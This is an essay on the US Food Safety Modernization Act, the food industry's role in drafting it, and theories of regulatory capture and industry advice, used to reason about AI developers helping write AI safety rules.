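# Writing safety rules with the regulated industry: the US Food Safety Modernization Act and AI

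## The food safety law and the question it raises for AI

The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) is a United States federal law that moved food regulation from reacting to outbreaks of illness towards preventing them. President Barack Obama signed it on 4 January 2011. It amends the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and was the first major overhaul of federal food safety law since that act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers the law and regulates nearly all food in the country except most meat and poultry, which the FSMA left under the Department of Agriculture.

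The Act comes up in arguments about AI because people often claim in summaries that it "was largely crafted by members of" the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), the trade group of the large food makers that the Act regulates. Companies that build advanced AI systems now help to write the laws, codes and standards that will bind them. The Act looks like an older case of the same thing, with more than a decade of results to examine.

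### The outbreaks behind the law

Between 2006 and 2010, contaminated products made people ill across the country, including many foods that few shoppers considered risky. The figures here come from the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act (P.L. 111-353)*, a briefing for members of Congress. In 2006, bagged fresh spinach from California contaminated with a dangerous strain of E. coli caused more than 200 confirmed illnesses and three deaths. In 2007, pet food ingredients from China were found to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted food appear higher in protein in laboratory tests. An unknown number of cats and dogs fell ill or died. A year later, melamine in Chinese infant formula sickened thousands of children there. Also in 2008, an unusual strain of Salmonella infected more than 1,400 people. Officials first suspected tomatoes,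 but later found the strain in serrano peppers and irrigation water on a Mexican farm.

The peanut outbreak of late 2008 and early 2009 was the most widespread. The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste to other manufacturers as ingredients. Salmonella in its products sickened more than 700 people in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths, and more than 200 companies recalled products. In August 2010, while the bill was waiting in the Senate, investigators found Salmonella on two Iowa egg farms, and the owners recalled more than 500 million eggs. The FDA's long-awaited egg safety rule had taken effect that July, when the outbreak was well under way.

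The FDA could not order a company to recall contaminated food, except infant formula. In September 2010 the health secretary and the FDA commissioner told members of Congress that this was "the biggest surprise to most people", in a letter printed in the Congressional Record under *FDA Food Safety Modernization Act* (2010). If a company refused a request to recall food, the FDA could warn the public or ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. Most companies cooperated, but Senator Richard Durbin said in the same debate that the Peanut Corporation of America had not recalled its products fully or quickly.

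Before the Act, the law also set no interval for inspections. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, the number of domestic food facilities registered with the FDA rose from 92,719 to 164,805, while inspections fell from 21,876 to 19,024. Outside a few categories such as seafood, juice and low-acid canned food, no FDA rule required manufacturers to work out in advance how their products might become contaminated and how to prevent it. The statute mostly defined what counted as unfit food, and officials stepped in after someone had found it.

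### What the Act does

The main parts are these, with section numbers from the FDA's *Full Text of the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA)*:

- Food facilities must write and follow a food safety plan, in which each one identifies its own hazards and the controls it will apply to them (section 103).
- The FDA must set standards for growing, harvesting and packing those fruits and vegetables where standards would reduce serious risks (section 105).
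- After a longer first round, the FDA must inspect high-risk domestic facilities at least every three years and the rest at least every five (section 201).
- The FDA can order a recall if a company declines to carry one out itself (section 206), and it can suspend a facility's registration, which stops the facility selling food (section 102).
- Importers must verify that their foreign suppliers produce food safely (section 301).
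- Private auditors can gain accreditation, under a system that the FDA sets up, to certify foreign food facilities (section 307).

Congress wrote much of the law as an outline and left the FDA to fill it in through rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules, usually by publishing a proposal and taking comments. Congress also authorised the spending without providing the money, so the FDA had to seek it in each year's budget. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at about $1.4 billion over five years.

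### Who wanted what

The GMA, which renamed itself the Consumer Brands Association in 2020, represented the big manufacturers. Major food industry groups had earlier opposed giving the FDA power to order recalls, but by the end of 2007 the GMA was asking the Senate to do so. *Finish the Congressional Plate* (2010), a newspaper article by the GMA's chief science officer, Robert Brackett, and the head of the Pew Charitable Trusts' health group, gives part of the reason. It says that outbreaks were reducing consumers' confidence and costing the industry millions of dollars in recalls and lost sales. Competition was another reason. Big buyers had begun to demand that their suppliers meet stricter private safety standards (Walmart did so from 2008), and a national law would hold those suppliers' laxer competitors to a common minimum.

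The retailers' trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, also backed recall powers, compulsory food safety plans and third-party certification, a position it repeated in *Food Safety Modernization Act Passes for the Third Time in U.S. House* (2010). National consumer groups supported the Act too, including Consumers Union, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, and Safe Tables Our Priority, which Nancy Donley founded after contaminated hamburger killed her young son. In September 2010, twenty-one organisations signed a joint letter asking the Senate leaders for a vote. By a count of the names in the Congressional Record, twelve represented business and nine represented consumers or public health. Common Dreams' *Historic Food Safety Bill Clears Senate* (2010) credits the consumer side, describing the Act as the culmination of more than ten years of research and advocacy by the Center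 for Science in the Public Interest.

The main dispute was over small farms. Senators Jon Tester and Kay Hagan proposed lighter duties for farms and food businesses that sell less than $500,000 of food a year, mostly direct to consumers or to local shops and restaurants. More than 125 organisations called the change critical to the survival of family farms and local food, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Pushes for Amendment to Controversial Senate Food Safety Bill* (2010). Large produce growers strongly opposed it. The Produce Marketing Association and 19 other groups had supported the bill but turned against it. The association's chief science officer, Bob Whitaker, told Food Safety News in its *Q&A* (2010) that "the pathogens don't know what size farm they're on". Congress kept the exemption anyway. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 25 on 30 November 2010. A procedural error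 forced a second Senate vote, and the House gave final approval on 21 December.

Whitaker's point is good food science, but a large grower who wanted to load costs onto small rivals would make the same point. An observer cannot infer his motive from his position alone, and much of the argument about the Act has the same problem.

### Capture or expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Co-drafting is a more neutral term for any arrangement in which regulated companies supply or negotiate the wording of the rules that will bind them. Either can occur without the other, and a rule the industry drafts can serve the public well. So even if GMA members largely crafted the Act, that would establish co-drafting but not capture. "Largely" already looks too strong, since big growers opposed an exemption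 that was included anyway.

People who see the law as a case of regulatory capture argue roughly that the outbreaks had made some law inevitable, so the big companies stopped resisting and began shaping it. They asked for duties they already met and resisted the ones that would have hurt them. *Written testimony of Robert Brackett* (Brackett, 2008), given to the Senate health committee on the GMA's behalf, offers some support for this account. Brackett opposed annual fees on food facilities to fund the FDA's work, new civil penalties, rigid inspection schedules, and giving inspectors "broad authority to review the adequacy of food safety plans". Under that last position, a company would need a plan, but an inspector would have limited room to find it inadequate.

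On the other reading, the GMA contributed practical knowledge that Congress lacked, and it asked for measures that would cost its own members money. Factories differ, and a plant's staff know its weak points far better than anyone in Washington. Durbin, who was no spokesman for the industry, gave the Senate this reason for having each business write its own plan. The same testimony by Brackett also supports this reading, since he wanted compulsory plans for every food company, a duty on importers to police their suppliers, and a power for the government to order recalls. Even the GMA's opposition to fees can be explained innocently, since it was lobbying at the time, alongside the Center for Science in the Public Interest, for a much larger FDA budget out of general taxation.

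### Four places where industry text can enter

Industry wording can enter a safety regime in at least three ways besides through Congress. Both readings leave these out by referring only to "the law".

The statute is the most visible place where industry can shape safety rules. In *Written Testimony of the Honorable Cal Dooley* (2007), Dooley, president of the Grocery Manufacturers Association, asked senators on its behalf for a recall power that would apply where there was a "reasonable probability" of "serious adverse health consequences or death". Section 206 of the Food Safety Modernization Act has the same test, though Congress had already used that phrase in another food provision earlier in 2007. In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic proposed amendments to SB 1047, a California bill on severe AI risks. The bill's author adopted several of them before the governor vetoed the bill.

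An agency or expert body then writes detailed rules that settle what the statute's general words require. The Grocery Manufacturers Association (2016), in slides on the FSMA, counted about 70 face-to-face meetings between its people and the FDA's leadership team for the Act from January 2013 to September 2015, and noted that "FDA listened". The nearest AI counterpart is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that signatories can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers commented on drafts of the code and joined workshops on it before it appeared in 2025.

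Section 103 lists what a food safety plan must cover, but each facility writes its own plan. A peanut butter maker, for example, decides which roasting step it relies on to kill Salmonella, subject to the FDA's rules and inspections. A 2025 California law, SB 53, similarly requires each of the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) to write and publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

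The last element is the third-party audit, done by an inspector from neither the company nor the government. The inspected company often chooses and pays the inspector, and industry may also write the checklist. Since 2000 the Global Food Safety Initiative, a project of retailers and manufacturers, has set the benchmark for private food audits. Both the peanut firm and the Iowa egg producer had passed private audits before their outbreaks. AI has no established auditing industry yet, but developers already invite outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, to examine their systems on terms of access that the two sides agree on.

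Outsiders can see less at each step down this list. Congress votes in public, and agencies publish the comments they receive. But a food company has to show its plan only to the FDA, on request, and an audit report usually goes to the client who paid for it. The claim about the GMA concerns the statute, where heavy influence by the industry would be easiest to spot.

### Why AI raises the same question

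AI developers are in the same position as the food makers, perhaps even more strongly. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards failed, and they keep much of this information inside the company. They would also have to follow any safety rule. A legislature that doesn't consult them risks writing requirements that nobody can meet or that miss the actual danger. If it relies on them, it is taking advice from companies that would face delay and expense under a strict rule.

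The dependence is worse for AI because food regulators could check a good deal for themselves. Public health laboratories can buy a jar of peanut butter and test it for Salmonella, and in the outbreaks above public officials traced the illness back to its source. Nobody can buy and test a model that has not left the developer's computers. Testing one takes access, computing power and specialist staff. Governments have only begun to build that kind of public capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and money to judge technical text without the industry's help. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best known of the new public testing bodies, examines models before release by agreement with the companies.

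The dispute over small producers also has a parallel in AI regulation, though the threshold is much higher. Congress exempted food businesses with sales under $500,000. California's SB 53 requires only frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, so a smaller company could train an equally capable model without having to publish one.

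## How to tell capture from expertise

The modern idea of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the article that made the idea famous, he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

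Stigler started from the fact that the state, unlike firms, can coerce people. An industry with political influence can ask the state to use that power to provide cash, barriers against new firms, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fixed prices. Cash is less attractive because new firms enter the industry to share it. Stigler thought this explained American oil import quotas, which cost the public about $5 billion a year. Receiving $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

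Voters put up with this because each of them loses little and few think the details are worth learning. The producers are few, well informed and have a lot at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

Stigler's main worked example was state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s every state had them, and the railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. He compared the limits across 48 states and found them looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were better. The first two results fit a contest between interest groups. But Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking up poor roads, so his own results don't rule out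 that the public interest also influenced the limits.

He also noticed that small firms do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. An exemption for small producers, like the one Congress gave small farms in the FSMA, therefore fits his theory, though it is harder to reconcile with a version in which the biggest firms get whatever they want.

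### A stricter standard of proof

Stigler told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss think much of the later research went wrong by following this advice. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they cite economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Finding winners therefore doesn't show that they arranged the outcome.

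They ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture:

1. A statement of what the public interest required, definite enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.
2. A demonstration that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. A demonstration that the industry meant to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The first is hard because people disagree about how to measure the public interest. Some would judge it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by economists' calculations of costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss ask only that the researcher state a view and defend it.

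Most claims of capture fail on the third. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to share the railroads' views more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss answer that it proves only what one interested observer expected. The GMA's note that "FDA listened" is weak evidence for the same reason, since it records the lobbyists' own opinion of their success.

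Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, as probably the closest American case to their standard for proving capture. The board had not allowed a single new trunk line between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Even so, they find little clear proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. They accept that a standard this high will miss some real capture. A trade group that gets its way in a private conversation may leave no record, so failing to prove capture does not show that none occurred.

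Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. With weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. With strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler paid little attention to this type and worried mostly about industries that wanted more regulation to keep competitors out. Both types can affect the same safety law. For example, one section might impose a strict duty that small firms struggle to meet, while another provides only a weak inspection power.

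Capture is harder to identify when officials come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss apply the same three requirements to it, so it isn't capture on their definition if the shared assumptions harm nobody or if firms did not set out to spread them.

### Lobbying as free labour

How lobbying works makes the third requirement even harder. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) lists several facts that don't fit the popular view that lobbyists buy votes or change minds. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. One careful study of the 1985 farm bill estimated that farm groups gave about $180 in extra contributions for a vote, which is surprisingly little if they were buying something valuable. Groups with hardly any money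 or votes to offer also get meetings, including the Center for Science in the Public Interest, the consumer group that campaigned for the food safety law.

Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators are short of time. A senator cares about a dozen subjects but has staff for only a few. A lobbyist who knows one subject well therefore offers research, draft amendments, speeches and head counts to a senator who already wants the same thing. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the senator has to put in some of their own resources to benefit from it. If it were a simple gift, the senator could spend most of the time saved on something else. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the senator likes it, and an aide drops other work to develop it with the lobbyist. The senator now does more on the lobbyist's subject and perhaps less on others, without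 having changed their mind about anything.

On this theory, a trade association's sentence in a bill shows that the association saved the sponsor drafting time. The sponsor may have wanted that provision for years. The industry influences which of the sponsor's many aims become law, and to show that influence a researcher would have to know what the sponsor would have worked on without the help. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), which models the limited resources of both lobbyists and policymakers, concludes that policymakers sometimes induce lobbyists to provide this help.

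Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can usually tell what a group wants, since its testimony and press releases are public and a lobbyist caught lying loses access. That seems right for broad aims but is less convincing for a technical clause, where a legislator can know that a company wants a lighter rule and still be unable to tell how much lighter the company has made it.

### Rules that cost competitors more

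A company may also support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety plan costs $20,000 a year to write and maintain, whatever the size of the business. That is 2 percent of sales for a firm that sells $1 million of food a year and 0.002 percent for one that sells $1 billion. The larger firm might support requiring the plan even if the requirement did nothing for safety.

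Conversable Economist (2022), discussing an essay by Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman, gives two examples of rules that may do good on balance but still favor larger or established firms over smaller ones. Proving to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, which established firms can bear more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 imposed costly new rules on banks, and many smaller banks left the business.

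Carpenter and Moss think some economists went too far in treating such patterns as proof of motive. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and called it "predation". Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and presumed the firms now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. But almost any fixed duty burdens small firms more, whoever wrote it, and a rule can stay in place because American law is hard to change or because the public likes it. Evidence of motive would be stronger if the large firms had asked for the expensive feature and opposed a cheaper version that was just as safe.

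Support from consumer groups doesn't settle whether a rule reflects capture or expertise. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the problem in 1983 with laws that ban Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists support the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Both groups help the law pass, but the Baptists give politicians a respectable argument for it, and the bootleggers' part is easy to overlook. "Bootleggers and Baptists" is now the name for any such coalition.

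The coalition also doesn't show that the law is bad. If Sunday closing reduces drunkenness, it does so however much the bootleggers earn. An observer can look for points where the two groups want different things. Baptists would want the police to chase bootleggers on Sundays and bootleggers would not, so the money the law provides for enforcement is better evidence of who shaped it than the list of its supporters.

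### When the industry should write the rule

The theories so far concern motive and cause. A separate question is whether a legislature that knows less than the industry would do better without its help. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) argues that keeping regulators away from industry may make policy reflect the public's view more closely, but that the public then loses the information companies produce when they try to influence a rule. Companies pay to produce this information because they hope to benefit.

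Economists use a simple model to quantify this trade. Suppose a legislature must decide how often factories test their floors and machines for Salmonella. The possible rules run from 0, the most frequent testing anyone proposes, to 1, the least frequent. One rule on this scale serves the public best, counting both illness and expense. The industry knows which rule that is, but the legislature considers every point equally likely. The industry wants a rule that is higher on the scale than the best one by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, which the legislature knows. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the rule adopted and the best one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

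If the legislature decides alone, it should pick the middle of the scale, 0.5. Its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the industry writes the rule, it always picks a point *b* too high, and the loss is *b*².

The third possibility is that the legislature listens to the industry and then writes the rule itself. This works less well than one might expect, because the industry has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, an industry that knew the right answer was 0.5 would claim 0.6. The legislature would expect that and subtract 0.1, the industry would expect the subtraction and claim more, and precise claims would soon mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an adviser in this position reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

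For a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, in effect "low" and "high", with the boundary at 0.3. The legislature picks the middle of the range the industry reports, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An industry whose true figure is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both rules. An industry with a lower figure prefers the lower rule and one with a higher figure prefers the higher rule, so the industry has no reason to cheat.

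Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general result. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, or the industry would misreport near the boundary. Since the ranges must fit between 0 and 1, the number of usable messages *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The average loss from listening is then

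1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the legislature would lose with *N* ranges of equal length, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. Jain and Roy also give the loss for a fourth arrangement, in which the industry writes the rule but the legislature fixes a ceiling in advance at 1 − *b*. In the example, the ceiling is a minimum amount of testing. The loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for any bias up to one half. These are the average losses at three levels of bias:

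| Industry's bias (*b*) | Legislature decides alone | Legislature listens, then writes | Industry writes | Industry writes under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At the two lower levels, the legislature does best to let the industry write the rule, and does much worse by listening. The same ranking holds whenever the industry can send two or more useful messages, because the second term in the formula is then at least *b*² by itself, so listening always leads to a larger loss than handing over the rule. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved a more general version: someone who depends on a better-informed agent should delegate rather than ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty.

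At a bias of 0.3, the legislature can no longer believe anything the industry says, and a rule the industry wrote would be worse than the legislature's uninformed guess. The draft and the guess are equally good at a bias of 0.289, the square root of 1/12, which is also the typical size of the legislature's error when it guesses. The rule of thumb is therefore to accept the industry's draft if the industry's bias is smaller than the legislature's own likely error. With a ceiling, the draft stays better than guessing until the bias reaches 0.5.

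The break-even bias is lower when the government has its own expertise. If its scientists can narrow the possible answers to half the scale, the loss from deciding alone falls by three quarters, from 0.083 to 0.021, and the break-even bias halves to 0.144. Letting an industry with a bias of 0.2 write the draft gives a loss of 0.040, which is better than the government deciding alone without the scientists but worse than deciding alone with them. By the same arithmetic, a government that cannot test AI models itself should accept more bias from developers than one that can. That expertise may be hard to acquire. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models a field where the firm holds the relevant knowledge and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's attempts to regulate itself.

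The word "capture" is also hard to apply in the model, because the answer depends on what the industry's rule is compared with. When the bias is 0.1, the industry deliberately writes every rule laxer than the public would want. That looks like capture when compared with the ideal rule, but it is a large improvement on what the legislature could have written by itself. Carpenter and Moss's concept of weak capture covers part of this, but they compare with having no regulation. A legislature that is going to regulate anyway needs to know what rule it would have produced without the industry's draft.

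### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that a legislature rarely knows the size of the industry's bias. A legislature that is unsure should be more cautious than its best estimate of the bias suggests, because the loss from letting the industry write the draft equals the square of the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average bias of 0.25 is below the break-even point, but the average loss is 0.125, well above the 0.083 from guessing.

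Uncertainty about motives also makes honest advisers less useful. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener doesn't know whether the adviser is biased. Even an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can convey the truth precisely only when it is low enough on the scale. In the testing example, the legislature can believe an industry that asks for frequent testing, because a biased one would not ask for it. But if an honest industry says that little testing is needed, the legislature can't tell it from a biased one.

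The model has a single number, but a real bill has many clauses, and its drafters can leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like this one, where the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, from models where the adviser can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In the second kind, a suspicious listener does well because an adviser with good news would have shared it, so silence suggests bad news. But the listener has to know what to ask about, and a senator who has never heard of a hazard won't notice that the draft omits it.

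The omission can also be unintentional. A ProMarket article on financial regulation describes officials whose picture is unrepresentative, even without political pressure or the promise of a job, because they rely on the industry for much of what they know about the economy and the effects of their own rules. This would often not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, though it might leave the public no better off than capture would.

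Industries are also seldom united. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied bills from 1999 to 2006 that would suspend American tariffs on particular imported inputs. Firms that used the input wanted the suspension, and domestic firms that competed with the import did not. The more competing firms objected, the less likely the suspension was, even allowing for lobbying spending. The researchers conclude that the objections carried real information. Companies can do some of the checking that a legislature can't, but only where their interests are opposed. If every company in an industry dislikes inspections, competition between them won't produce a good argument for inspecting.

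The loss of 0.010 in the table depends on the legislature leaving the industry's text alone. If the legislature knew the bias was 0.1 and could change the draft, it would tighten the rule by 0.1. The drafters would expect this and write something looser, so the draft would again convey only rough information and the loss would return to 0.031. In a related 1987 argument about Congress, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel showed that a legislature can gain by limiting its own right to amend a committee's bill, because the committee then has a reason to become expert and to use what it learns. Dessein similarly found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

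That result is uncomfortable for anyone who sees legislative scrutiny as the natural safeguard, but it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Listening may work better in practice than in theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people with a reason to be vague frequently told the other side more than the model predicts. The squared loss is also questionable, because it treats a rule that is too strict as just as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. Where many people could die, a lax rule may be much worse, and the bias a legislature can safely accept would then be smaller.

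### Tests to apply to a law

None of these theories supplies a single decisive test, but together they suggest what to look for in drafts, testimony and official records.

- Find an account of what the public needed that predates the lobbying and comes from outside the industry, such as an outbreak investigation or a government audit. Compare the final text with it.
- Put the successive drafts in order beside the industry's dated requests. Capture is a good explanation for a change that follows a request, departs from the public need and has no other obvious sponsor. Shared wording is weak evidence by itself.
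- Ask whether the large firms sought duties they did not already meet. If they sought only familiar ones, and opposed cheaper alternatives that were equally safe, they may have been raising rivals' costs.
- Look at the clauses on which consumer groups and the industry disagreed, especially those on money, inspection and penalties, and see who won.
- Look for hazards that the industry knew about and the text omits.
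- Check whether firms with opposing interests, and people outside the industry, saw the wording in time to object.
- Find out whether anyone working for the public could judge the technical text and was able to change it. Where nobody could, the outcome depended on how far the industry's interest happened to differ from the public's.

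## Who wrote the Food Safety Modernization Act

The claim that GMA members largely crafted the Act circulates without a citation. The nearest thing to a source is the association's testimony to the Senate health committee. In December 2007 Dooley said the industry was "eager to work with Congress to craft modernized food safety legislation". Four months later Brackett thanked the senators for being willing "to work with us to craft food safety legislation". Lobbyists often say such things to a committee, and both men spoke before Senator Durbin introduced the bill that became the Act. Their remarks are evidence that the GMA wanted to help with the drafting and that senators were prepared to listen, but not of who wrote any particular clause.

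Oldfield (2015) gives a much fuller account in *Public and Private Regulation*, a doctoral study for which she interviewed 37 people between November 2013 and September 2014, including trade association staff, consumer and small-farm advocates, regulators and Senate aides. She concludes that the bill combined proposals from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), the GMA and the FDA. Her interviewees generally agreed that consumer groups had put food safety on the political agenda and kept it there, but that the bill would not have passed without the industry's support.

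That is good evidence about the coalition behind the Act, but weaker evidence about individual clauses. Oldfield's interviewees were recalling events from at least three years earlier, and only two were Senate staff and three came from food manufacturing. She also read testimony and press reports, but she did not trace each clause through successive drafts.

### Three sets of proposals

The GMA released its plan, the Four Pillars, in the autumn of 2007. As Oldfield describes it, importers would have to ensure the safety of the food they brought in. The FDA would speed up entry for imports that were under stricter private oversight, help foreign governments improve their controls, and get more staff, equipment and laboratories. None of this would have given the FDA new authority to enforce its rules.

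The FDA published its own Food Protection Plan that November. The agency wanted Congress to let it require preventive controls, order recalls, see more company records, charge fees and accredit private inspectors for imports. CSPI went further in a May 2009 white paper, calling for compulsory controls in every factory, enforceable standards for produce, more inspections, powers to recall and detain food, civil and criminal penalties, and protection for whistleblowers.

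Dooley's request for a power to order recalls seems to conflict with Oldfield's description of the Four Pillars, but it was apparently an addition to that plan. The Four Pillars covered imported food, and Dooley told the senators only that many of his recommendations came from it. The association's requests kept growing after that. Dooley had asked only for modernised controls on packaged foods, whereas Brackett wanted every food company to have a written safety plan. In March 2009, Henry told a House subcommittee that the GMA strongly supported the version of that requirement already in the House and Senate bills (*Testimony of Dr. Craig Henry*, 2009).

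These dates make it hard to credit the GMA with the Act's central idea. When Brackett asked for compulsory plans, the FDA had already asked for them for high-risk foods, though the GMA's request was broader. The idea is also much older than either request. It comes from a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, in which a factory works out where contamination could occur and controls those points. The Department of Agriculture began requiring this method for meat and poultry in 1996. *Food Safety in the 111th Congress* (Johnson, Lister and colleagues, 2010) reports that a federal advisory committee recommended the following year that all food businesses follow common principles but that each develop its own plan to suit its products and processes. This recommendation came more than ten years before the Act, so letting each company write its own plan was not necessarily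 a concession to the industry.

CSPI's white paper can't be the origin of the text either, because Durbin had introduced his bill by early March 2009, two months before the paper's date. Oldfield treats the paper as a summary of an agenda that consumer groups had promoted for decades. If that is right, as seems plausible, the text came from ideas that many people shared rather than from a single author.

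### Why large companies wanted a law

Large companies wanted a law partly because their customers' private safety standards bound them but not all of their rivals. Meeting the standards also took suppliers time and money because different buyers wanted different audits, and there was little evidence that any audit worked better than another. The Global Food Safety Initiative tried to reduce the duplication by setting minimum requirements for audit schemes, so that buyers could treat approved schemes as equivalent. But buyers did not always insist on certified food, so a supplier that had paid for certification could still lose a sale to one that had not.

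Many produce growers also came to want common rules after the 2006 spinach outbreak, when demand for leafy greens fell sharply. California's leafy greens industry asked the state's agriculture department to develop a marketing agreement, a legal device from the 1930s that lets an industry adopt common rules under public oversight. Arizona's industry did the same. Companies that joined had to meet set safety measures in their fields, and government inspectors checked that they did. The two agreements eventually covered about 90 percent of the leafy greens grown in the United States. Growers outside the agreements generally opposed the rules. The Department of Agriculture considered a national agreement but dropped it after Congress passed the FSMA.

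Florida's tomato growers already ran an extensive safety and tracing scheme when the FDA warned consumers off tomatoes during the 2008 Salmonella outbreak. They told officials that the scheme showed their crop was safe, but the FDA kept its warning in place. The growers say they lost a season's crop and revenue before investigators found the strain in peppers. Oldfield reports that the produce industry concluded it needed the FDA to recognise its safety practices, which a federal standard could achieve.

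All this fits the theory that companies support rules that cost their rivals more, but other evidence counts against it. Large manufacturers would have paid little for several of their requests. They already had safety plans, the produce standards would apply to farmers, and a recall power matters only to a company that refuses to recall its products. But a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would want detailed, expensive rules, and Brackett argued against those. He wanted each company to choose its own controls beyond what existing regulations required. The produce associations were also asking for federal standards, so the manufacturers were not imposing them on unwilling growers. And because the peanut outbreak had come from a supplier whose ingredients went into other companies' products, a law that bound such suppliers was in the interest of both large manufacturers and consumers.

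### What the association asked for and what it got

Johnson and colleagues, analysts at the Congressional Research Service, compared the House and Senate bills on 1 December 2010, the day after the Senate vote. The House later accepted the Senate's text, so the analysts' description of the Senate bill also applies to the Act. In the table, 2007 refers to Dooley's testimony, 2008 to Brackett's and 2009 to Henry's.

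| Provision | GMA's position | House bill, 2009 | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety plans | 2007: modernise controls on packaged food. 2008, 2009: require a plan from every company | Required, with hazards reviewed at least every two years | Required, with hazards reviewed at least every three years; some small businesses exempt |
| Produce standards | Supported in all three years; in 2008 and 2009, where risk and science justify them | Standards for crops where needed to limit serious risks | Much the same, with variances for local growing conditions; some small farms exempt |
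| Importer checks | Supported in all three years | Importers register, pay $500 a year and verify their suppliers' controls | Importers verify their suppliers; no registration fee |
| Expedited entry | Supported in all three years | Voluntary scheme for importers that meet higher standards | Voluntary scheme, paid for by the importers that join |
| Mandatory recall | Supported in all three years, if a company refuses to act and the risk is serious | FDA can halt distribution of food that may cause harm, and order an immediate recall if the threat is imminent | FDA can order a recall if serious harm is reasonably probable and the company has declined to act |
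| Registration fees | 2007, 2008: opposed. 2009: not mentioned | $500 a year for each facility, up to $175,000 per company | None |
| Reinspection fees | 2007: opposed all fees on the industry. 2008: opposed these by name | Facility pays the full cost | Facility pays the full cost; total normally capped at $25 million a year |
| Civil penalties | 2008: opposed | New penalties for food violations | Only for defying a recall order |
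| FDA review of plans | 2008: accepted review, but opposed broad authority to judge whether plans are adequate | High-risk plants must also send the FDA test results that show dangerous contamination | Companies must show plans and supporting records on request |
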